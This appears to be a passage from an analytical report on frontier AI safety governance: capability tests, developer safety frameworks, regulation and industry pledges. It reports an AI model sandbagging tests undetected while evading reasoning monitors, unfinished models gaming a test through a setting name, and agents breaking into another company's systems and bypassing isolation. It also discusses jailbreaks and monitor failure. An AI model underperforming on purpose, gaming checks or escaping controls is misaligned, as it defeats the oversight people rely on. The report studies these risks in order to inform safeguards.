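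It is harder to show that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one. A working exploit proves that a model can write exploits, but a failed test may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers didn't draw it out, or that the test measured the wrong thing. Results from OpenAI's models make Anthropic's conclusion more plausible, though only indirectly. GPT-6 Astra reached none of the four thresholds for novel threats. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found mixed changes in biological ability and no distinct jump.

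Mowshowitz's doubt is about the next model, and tests of Mythos 5.2 can't show how far that model will be from the threshold. The move from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra shows that a single new model can go up a level. Anthropic would have to repeat the tests often enough, including during training, to catch such a change early.

The best evidence on whether any of these biological tests measure real uplift comes from a randomised trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports how 153 novices performed on a set of tasks in a real laboratory. About half could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. About 5 percent of those with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the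 five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement in the success rate, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.6.

The models did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers, but they may have helped moderately. Only four or five people in each group completed the core tasks, and a trial of that size would usually miss even a doubling of the completion rate.

The trial took place in the same summer that OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology, a level defined by meaningful help to novices. Either the trial missed a real effect, or OpenAI took precautions before the model could give novices that much help. A safety margin is supposed to trigger precautions early, but the second explanation would suggest that high scores on written questions overstate how much a model helps someone who has to handle cells and equipment.

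Developers can't assume the result holds for the models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra had the highest scores SecureBio had seen on two virology tests, and nobody knows how much of that improvement would carry over to a laboratory. Trials like this are also slow. Hong and colleagues published their results on mid-2025 models in February 2026, while OpenAI now releases major models a few months apart. Developers can use the trials to check how scores on written tests relate to real performance, but they can't run one before every release.

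### What tests can miss

The most basic objection to capability thresholds is that a model has to exist before anyone can test it. OpenAI was already using Astra internally when it found that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities, and had to stop any work that didn't meet its new security rules. Testing can itself be dangerous. In what OpenAI calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, AI agents taking a cyber test broke into another company's systems. A threshold that only controls release would not prevent such an incident. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" its existing framework, and it temporarily slowed some training. Testing unfinished versions during training gives earlier warning, but only of abilities that have already appeared.

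Tests can also understate what a model can do. Refusals alone lowered Astra's score on the laboratory questions by 15 percentage points. Results also depend on the time, tools and number of attempts that testers allow. Developers reduce the problem by testing versions without refusals and giving the model generous resources, as OpenAI did with 64 assistants, but they can't rule out that users will later find ways to get more out of the model.

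A badly designed test can overstate or understate what a model can do. In one that OpenAI has now retired, the model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that exactly one would. Some unfinished versions of Astra worked this out from the phrase "single_true" in the name of a computer setting. The finished model scored 0 percent, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.6 percent. Picking one protein at random would be right a fifth of the time, so the finished model's score may have had as much to do with how it answered as with what it knew.

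More private test data would help. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a newer OpenAI test in which the model estimates how likely each experiment is to support a hypothesis. The test is based on 21 results from seven academics, and the model can't have memorised them because they are unpublished. But 21 results are too few to measure small improvements, and predicting experimental results is only an indirect measure of a dangerous ability.

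A harder problem is that a model might deliberately do badly on tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform in tests without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade the systems monitoring its reasoning. OpenAI had not found Astra doing this on its own. Still, the monitors missed underperformance that researchers knew was happening, so they provide little reassurance that they would catch it in other cases. OpenAI also found that some models reason about how they will be graded, which could change their behavior even if they have no plan to deceive.

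These problems affect negative results much more than positive ones, because a model can hide an ability but can't fake a working break-in to a real browser. So capability tests are better at proving that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. A developer that takes this seriously will apply safeguards when it can't rule out a dangerous ability, as OpenAI did in August.

The developer largely decides whether a model has reached a capability threshold, because it writes the threshold, chooses the tests, sets the pass marks and judges the result. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide. Those leaders have an obvious interest in finding that a valuable new model is under the threshold. Frequent changes to the tests also make it harder for outsiders to compare results, even when the company has good reasons for the changes.

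OpenAI's rating of Astra delayed a major product, which shows that companies don't always grade themselves leniently, but one case under heavy public attention is weak evidence about the others. Outside testers provide some check. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before release. It reported that an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening when OpenAI's separate biological filters were off, and OpenAI corrected this. OpenAI takes SecureBio's results into account but still sets the rating itself.

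### Compute to select, tests to judge

Capability tests are more informative than a compute count but come later, so a regulator can use both. A model's planned compute determines whether the developer must test it, and the test results determine which lasting safeguards it needs. This two-stage scheme builds on Heim and Koessler's filter.

The scheme overcomes the objection about timing only if some precautions begin at the first stage, as Heim and Koessler allow. A developer that expects a run to exceed the compute threshold could protect the model's weights and isolate its training environment from the start, then relax these measures if tests find nothing dangerous. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had strict controls around Astra before August 6. But developers of large, harmless models would pay for some protection they didn't need.

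The scheme still misses small distilled models, because they use too little compute to trigger the tests. A regulator could, for example, also require the full tests for any model that does about as well on a cheap general benchmark as models already known to be dangerous. This would work better for models missed by accident than for models whose developers deliberately game the benchmark. The scheme improves the choice of which models to test, but it can't correct bad tests or biased grading.

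### Who decides under the US order of June 2026

The American government has begun choosing models to examine without a public threshold of either kind. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. In late July it was still unclear which models counted as frontier models for this purpose, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026).

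In practice, officials have decided case by case. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article concludes that this approach works like a licensing system.

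Unlike a fixed numerical threshold, case-by-case decisions let officials respond to a dangerous ability whatever the model's compute or the developer's revenue. But a developer can't predict these decisions as it can predict crossing 10^26 operations, and it can't prepare for a test without knowing the standard. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders could not check whether officials were applying the same standard to every company.

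## What developers promise to do once a threshold is crossed

When a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer's frontier safety framework calls for precautions that range from protecting the model's weights to halting its development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve include safeguards on the use of a released model, and eleven include protection for model weights. Nine set conditions for holding back a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. All twelve also provide for updates to the framework. These counts show only whether a framework has each element, so two companies' promises to halt development may differ greatly in strength.

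### Protecting the weights

Most other precautions are useless against someone who steals a model's weights, because the thief can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. OpenAI therefore requires security controls while a model at its High level is still in development, but requires safeguards against misuse only by release.

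Anthropic (2026) still publishes the security plans it drew up in 2024 for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the protections it now applies to models that can help people make known biological weapons. Under those plans, an employee who needs a model's weights has to give a reason, confirm their identity with a hardware device and get approval for temporary access, and company computers run only approved software. Anthropic also planned to put fake weights on its systems, since anyone who opens them is probably an intruder.

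Anthropic narrowed the standard in May 2025 to exclude theft by all sophisticated insiders and by any insiders compromised by a state, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards) was more likely to cause than a theft. This argument is fair for that danger, but weaker for a model that could speed up a foreign government's weapons research, because a single theft would be enough to cause harm.

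For more dangerous abilities, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry reach roughly level 4 on a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, which means resisting most operations by the best state-backed hackers. Anthropic itself promises ambitious research projects on security, but not that they will reach level 4 by any date.

### Safeguards on use and staged release

A customer can misuse a model without stealing it, and no single filter catches every dangerous request, so Anthropic's 2024 plans describe four layers of safeguards. Access controls determine which users get which version of the safeguards. Classifiers, which are separate AI models, read each request and check the answer as the main model writes it, so they can cut it off partway. A slower system then reviews completed conversations. A cheap model scans them all, and a stronger one examines anything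 suspicious. The fourth layer is retraining the classifiers to block new jailbreaks as the company discovers them.

Layered safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose the classifiers stop 95 percent of dangerous requests, and the later review on its own would catch 80 percent in time to prevent harm. If their failures are independent, 1 percent of dangerous requests get past both. But if disguises that get past the classifiers usually get past the reviewing model too, the figure could be close to 5 percent.

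These safeguards also have drawbacks. OpenAI's new monitoring after the Astra tests increases compute use by about 20 percent, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Filters block legitimate work, such as vaccine research, so Anthropic exempts some customers after checking how trustworthy they are and how useful their work is.

The same vetting lets a developer release a model in stages, first to a small group of trusted users and then, after watching what they do with it, more widely. This is particularly useful when a model has hacking abilities, because defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tool. Staged release works only while the developer controls access. A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so it has to find any problem beforehand.

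### Limits on internal use

Limits on internal use guard against employees who might misuse a version without filters, and against sabotage by the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes different precautions for each stage of a model's life. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). Before and during internal use, it tests whether a model follows its developers' intentions and monitors what it does. It adds stronger protections against misuse when it releases a model to the public.

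Anthropic plans to log all critical development work once its models greatly speed up AI research, and to have AI systems search the logs for intruders, suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and training data at odds with its published principles for its models. Human reviewers could never read that much material, but a deceptive model might be doing some of the searching. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic says that AI systems may by then have produced much of the evidence that they are safe, so assessors should consider whether the systems manipulated it.

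Anthropic added a waiting period in November 2026. After training any model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). This gives testers two weeks before any fault in the new model can spread to the next one. If Anthropic trained such a model every three months, the wait would take up about 15 percent of the time it could use each model for that research. The company calls the rule experimental and decides for itself which models advance the frontier.

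### Who signs off

Sign-off rules make identifiable people responsible for a decision that might otherwise result from commercial pressure, though they don't block any particular attack. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report, which the company publishes every three to six months, and decide what to do about its findings. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its directors.

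If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. This extra check is sensible because a company in a race will always be tempted to argue that its rivals would do the same damage anyway.

Anthropic must also get an outside review if a report covers a model past its automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. The reviewers can publish their disagreements, but they can't stop a release.

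### When a developer would stop

The next table compares five frameworks. Anthropic's entry is based on its July 2026 policy, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2. OpenAI's is based on its April 2025 framework, and the other three come from METR's December 2025 comparison.

| Developer | Trigger | Required safeguard | Halting condition | Freedom to change the policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
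| Anthropic | Known or novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Company plans for each threshold, with public risk reports | Delay if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if it falls short of competitors that all have strong safeguards | Board approves changes after consulting the trust, and Anthropic publishes them by the date they take effect |
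| OpenAI | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | High: security during development, other safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | No release at High, and no further development at Critical, without adequate safeguards | Provides for updates, and can adjust safeguards in response to a rival's release |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment | Weight security and safeguards on deployment | Has conditions for halting both release and development | Provides for updates |
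| Meta | Moderate, high or critical risk in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, judged by how much the model would help carry out a threat scenario | Weight security and safeguards on deployment | Stops development if it can't mitigate a critical risk | Provides for updates |
| xAI | Numerical thresholds for malicious use and loss of control | Weight security and safeguards on deployment | Has conditions for halting release, but none for development | Provides for updates |

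Vague wording, such as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize", can weaken even a firm halting condition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify how confident the company has to be, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". If OpenAI's leaders thought a safeguard had a 70 percent chance of working, they couldn't determine from the framework whether that was enough. xAI's framework is looser still, since it outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

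A company can also loosen a promise by redefining its trigger. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. If progress normally multiplies effective computing power by 9 each year, doubling the pace would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), which is two years' progress in one. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that the overall pace has to double. So if progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, but AI assistance keeps it at the old rate, the threshold isn't met, even though progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI.

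Anthropic explains that it wants to detect runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace of progress may stay steady. This is a reasonable definition of runaway progress, but under it, a company's models could produce half of its progress without the company crossing the threshold. By then, the company would already have strong reasons to check those models for sabotage.

### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

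Anthropic's original policy had a much clearer condition for pausing. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the original policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the company would have had to pause if a model was about to reach the next level and adequate protections weren't ready.

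On February 24, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, citing two years of experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the safeguards that would keep risk reliably low are now among the industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Anthropic also publishes a safety roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments".

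Anthropic's main reason was that catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had also come to believe that listing specific controls for future models was too rigid.

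Two promises to delay remain, both limited to models past the automated-research threshold. Anthropic will delay if it has or will soon have such a model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic's own protections fall short of theirs. The first promise is unlikely to apply soon, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The second requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one careless or secretive company can prevent it from applying.

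Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the revision broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Nine months later, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the February revision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, along with people who want faster AI development. The statement received more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (November 2026).

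The critics are right that a promise to pause matters most when competition is fierce, because a developer then has the most to lose by pausing. A policy that makes an exception for competition gives the public little assurance in that case. But the old promise was never absolute. Anthropic warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, and it could always revise the policy. The revision dropped a promise that Anthropic might have broken under pressure. The new policy is more honest about what the company might do, but it also removes the embarrassment that breaking the promise would have caused.

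Events in November 2026 gave both sides some support. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic said in a securities filing on November 10 that it had met its automated-research threshold. Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold by itself, but the company based its finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the company's models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold, although METR agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Zinner reports that METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from Anthropic's private figures, just under the threshold of 2.

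Crossing the threshold now commits Anthropic to the security research and logging already described, to systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and to jailbreak testing that outperforms its outside bug hunters. None of these commitments requires the company to slow down. Under the 2024 policy, it would probably have had to show that it had adequate safeguards before training or deploying such models.

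On November 30, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, which is how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. These decisions show that Anthropic can act cautiously without a binding promise. They also weaken its argument against such promises, at least for short delays. A company a few months ahead of or behind its competitors could absorb a six-week delay, so Anthropic could presumably have promised one in advance. The argument is much stronger against promising an open-ended pause, which could last years if the missing safeguard is protection against a state's hackers.

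Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a halting condition of a kind, but he gives no test for whether it has been met. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

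### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI promises safeguards, but its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, a news report, links the clause to growing competitive pressure.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

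The reasoning is that a filter prevents little harm if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, but this is true only if the rival's model is about as good. If an attacker is twice as likely to succeed with OpenAI's model as with the rival's, removing OpenAI's filters still does a lot of damage. The last condition also lets the least careful developer influence everyone else. If a rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet the condition with weak ones, and the remaining protection would come from OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk.

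An open-weight model is most likely to trigger the clause, because users can remove its safeguards. In some areas, such models are only about half a year behind the best closed ones, so this could realistically happen. But OpenAI would have to announce an adjustment, so outsiders could at least challenge it, which is harder to do with a vague phrase like "sufficiently minimize".

The clause still appears to be in force. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after the Hugging Face break-in, and the rewrite could change or remove the clause. But OpenAI still relied on the framework announced in April 2025 when it rated Astra as Critical on September 1, and there has been no sign of a replacement since.

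### From promise to legal duty

California's SB 53 makes part of this system compulsory. A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets its capability thresholds, reduces the risks it finds, protects unreleased weights, governs itself and handles risks from using its own models. A company that breaks its published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Each fine would be at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company large enough to be covered, so the publicity may deter companies more than the fine does.

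SB 53 does not set the thresholds or specify when a company must stop. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. A company would violate the law if it promised to withhold a model and then released it, but not if it changed the promise first. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because the state can enforce every specific commitment.

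The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further in what it requires. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the code gives signatories a recognised way to meet the AI Act's binding duties on systemic risk. They must define measurable risk tiers based at least partly on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached, so a company whose model reaches its top tier has to define a higher one. Signatories must also decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before going ahead. They write the tiers and make that decision themselves, but the European Commission can question their reasoning and fine them for breaching the Act.

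These rules have already widened what OpenAI assesses. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), explaining how it meets SB 53 and the European code. This document has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not tracked categories in the Preparedness Framework. It has no separate tier for AI self-improvement, which the Preparedness Framework includes as a tracked category.

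OpenAI says that it keeps its practices beyond current legal requirements in the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy. This separation makes it easier to see what the law requires, but it may leave a company's most ambitious promises outside the framework that California can enforce. It is uncertain whether a court would treat the voluntary policy as part of the legal one. This matters most for promises to halt, which SB 53 doesn't require a company to make.

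## Industry bodies and joint pledges

A frontier safety framework covers only the company that wrote it, and some precautions work only if several developers take them. If one company finds a new jailbreak, its rivals' models may have the same weakness, and the rivals can repair it only if someone warns them. Developers can also share the cost of research they all need, speak jointly to governments, and agree on tests so that their results are comparable.

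Industry bodies and joint pledges can also set a common minimum for safeguards. If only one company pays for expensive safeguards, such as OpenAI's extra monitoring since the Astra tests, it has higher costs than its rivals. A common minimum removes that disadvantage because they all pay. Agreeing to slow down together would go much further and raises questions of competition law. Industry bodies and joint pledges have mostly kept to less demanding forms of cooperation.

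### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that large technology companies founded in 2016. Its partners also include universities, media organisations and civil society groups. In April 2023 it began writing shared protocols for releasing large-scale models. According to the Partnership on AI's *PAI Is Collaboratively Developing Shared Protocols for Large-Scale AI Model Safety*, a steering committee had already been meeting for six months, with members from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Alan Turing Institute, Anthropic, DeepMind, IBM and Meta. The committee started with release because it affects how far a model spreads and how people use it.

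The result was the Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), which the group later expanded after public comments. A developer selects the type of model it has and the way it plans to release it, and receives a matching list of practices. The most demanding type is "Paradigm-shifting or Frontier", meaning a cutting-edge general-purpose model that significantly advances the state of the art. The guidance lists four signs of such a model:

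- It is significantly more capable than existing models.
- It has far more parameters, or took far more compute, than is standard.
- It shows self-learning abilities beyond those of current AI.
- It can take actions in the real world and doesn't only process information.

A model needs to show only some of these signs, and a developer unsure between two types should choose the more capable one.

This definition contains no numbers and is out of date. The Partnership on AI's guidance website lists GPT-4 and chatbots such as Claude as examples of the middle type, so the top type was mostly for models that did not yet exist. The last sign is now too broad, because AI agents routinely send email and run code in late 2026. A developer who took that sign literally would have to put many ordinary products in the top type.

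Under the guidance, the developer of a frontier model still in closed development should forecast the model's abilities before building it, start on a smaller scale, and test for risks at each step. The developer should have cybersecurity measures in place from the start. Before release, it should evaluate the model internally and have staff and outside experts try to make it misbehave. Recommended extras include bug bounties and sharing security lessons with the rest of the industry. The developer should also pay the workers who label its data more than the local living wage and disclose the model's environmental impact.

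The companies' own frontier safety frameworks don't include the last two items, which probably reflect the Partnership's wider membership. But the guidance doesn't name any ability that should stop a release. The Partnership asks each developer to write its own rules on when not to release a model, and has no penalty for a developer that ignores them.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, the week after they and three other companies met President Biden to discuss voluntary safeguards, according to AIwire's *Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic Form Coalition for Responsible AI* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum focuses on severe risks, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Each of the six members has one board seat.

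The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists three conditions for membership. A company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, have a documented record of safety work, and clearly intend to contribute to the Forum. Requiring a safety record protects the Forum's credibility, but it could also keep out the developers that most need its warnings. xAI, for example, has one of the five largest computing fleets among AI developers but was not among the Forum's six members.

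In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about three subjects. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists them as vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data; threats, such as a group trying to steal or manipulate a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons. Sharing is voluntary and limited to members. The agreement's main contribution was legal. Rivals that exchange confidential information risk breaking competition law and exposing trade secrets, so the companies' lawyers had to define what they could safely discuss.

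The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members had used its information-sharing channel to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and to develop guidance on requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum also planned a pilot with companies outside its membership. The update gives no figures for how many warnings members had sent, how quickly they sent them, or how many led to a fix. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a member that found a serious flaw would report it within a day or keep it to itself.

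In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argued that the three activities in its title need separate systems. This is sensible, because a rival developer needs the technical details of a jailbreak, while a regulator needs to know what went wrong and who is responsible. The Forum's private channel therefore does not replace the reports of critical safety incidents that California requires.

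The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list includes 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. The technical reports cover capability assessments, thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and cyber risks, and mostly describe what members already do. In the report on thresholds, for example, the Forum says that all six members have a framework and that each framework covers at least two of three areas: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous behaviour.

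A shared vocabulary makes the members' frameworks easier to compare but does not set a common minimum standard. The members agree on the core biological threshold, but each company decides how large an uplift counts as "significant". The Forum's reports do not oblige a member to hold back a model because another member would.

The Forum also helps pay for outside research through the AI Safety Fund, which began in late 2023 with money from the four founding companies and several philanthropies. The fund has $12 million. Its first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and a second round in November 2025 gave more than $5.2 million to 11. SecureBio used a grant to build the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions on practical problems in virus research. Another grantee wrote roughly 1,000 test prompts on bacterial weapons.

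These tests are a public good, because no developer has much reason to pay for a test that all its rivals can use. But the sums are tiny. At Heim and Koessler's assumed price of $1.80 an hour for an H100, $12 million would pay for about four hours of the computing capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and the Forum's $3 million revenue in the 2025 financial year would pay for about one hour. The funding also creates a conflict of interest, because some of it comes from companies whose models the grantees may later judge.

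### Four joint pledges

Companies have also made promises directly to governments. The next table compares four of these pledges.

| Pledge | Companies | Models covered | Main promises | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven at first, later 16 | Generative models more powerful than the industry frontier, with GPT-4 and others as examples | Testing, security for weights, information sharing, public reports, labels for AI-generated content | None |
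| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced | Publish a safety framework with thresholds, and stop if safeguards can't keep risk below them | None, but each company had to publish by February 2025 |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | "Frontier models", with no reported definition | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor, a board committee | "Morally binding" |
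| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine or ten, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral | "Frontier models", undefined | Common evaluation framework, disclosure of risks, shutdown mechanisms, incident alerts | None |

The White House published the first pledge as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The original signers were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The pledge's eight commitments include testing models for biological and cyber risks before release, investing in protecting unreleased weights, and establishing or joining a body that develops shared safety standards. Four of the signers founded the Forum within days.

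The commitments about particular models apply only to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier". If "current" means July 2023, they now cover a huge number of models, including small ones that outperform GPT-4. If the frontier moves as new models are released, they don't apply to a company's new model that is only the second-best in the world. Under either reading, the companies exempted every model they had already released.

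The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), which companies agreed to at a summit in Seoul, define frontier AI by comparison with the most advanced models, much as the EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities. They have the widest geographical reach of the four, with signers including Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral from France and G42 from the United Arab Emirates.

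The Seoul pledge is also the only one of these that requires companies to stop under some condition. Each company had to specify the level of risk it would consider intolerable and promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep the risk below that level. This is a joint version of the commitment to pause that Anthropic dropped from its own policy in February 2026. A policy that lets a developer continue because its rivals are continuing is hard to reconcile with the pledge's wording. But companies set their own thresholds, so a company could argue that it considers a risk intolerable only if that risk adds to the danger from other developers, and no one has the authority to reject that argument.

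President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Anthropic's Amodei, xAI's Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg signed alongside Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company committed to four layers of control:

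1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

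The layers are well chosen in that each checks the one before it, but they govern how a company supervises itself without setting how much risk it may take. A company could follow all four and still release a model that its rivals would consider too dangerous. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the Accord creates no new legal requirements. The signers did accept that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

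*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that the companies had already adopted several of the Accord's practices, and that these had not always worked. For example, the model behind the Hugging Face break-in had bypassed a control meant to isolate it from the internet. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the Accord as the administration's response to a series of such failures, and Amodei called it only "a start".

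France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on November 9. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups as signers that day, and the declaration remained open to new signers. The next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but only nine companies, because it omitted Japan's Sakana AI. The wording also differs slightly, as the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the matters needing immediate results and the Canadian version does not.

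Developers that signed the Paris Call promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The Accord has no explicit equivalent, and this difference matters because several of the year's incidents happened during testing. The developers also acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", modifying an open-weight model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, but did not promise a specific remedy.

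The Paris Call is weaker than the Accord on outside testing. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in ways consistent with their existing practices. A company that allows no outside testing now could probably continue to refuse it without breaking the pledge. The promises on incidents are also cautious: the signers will share alerts, but they agreed only to explore whether a joint mechanism would help. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticised the declaration as lacking teeth.

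The definitions have become vaguer over time. The White House commitments named models to compare against, the Seoul commitments gave a one-sentence definition, and the Paris Call has none. This does little harm while the signers are a few companies that plainly build frontier models. It would matter for a company like Hugging Face, which signed the Paris Call and is best known for hosting other developers' models, and it would matter if a government wanted to turn the pledges into law.

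### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

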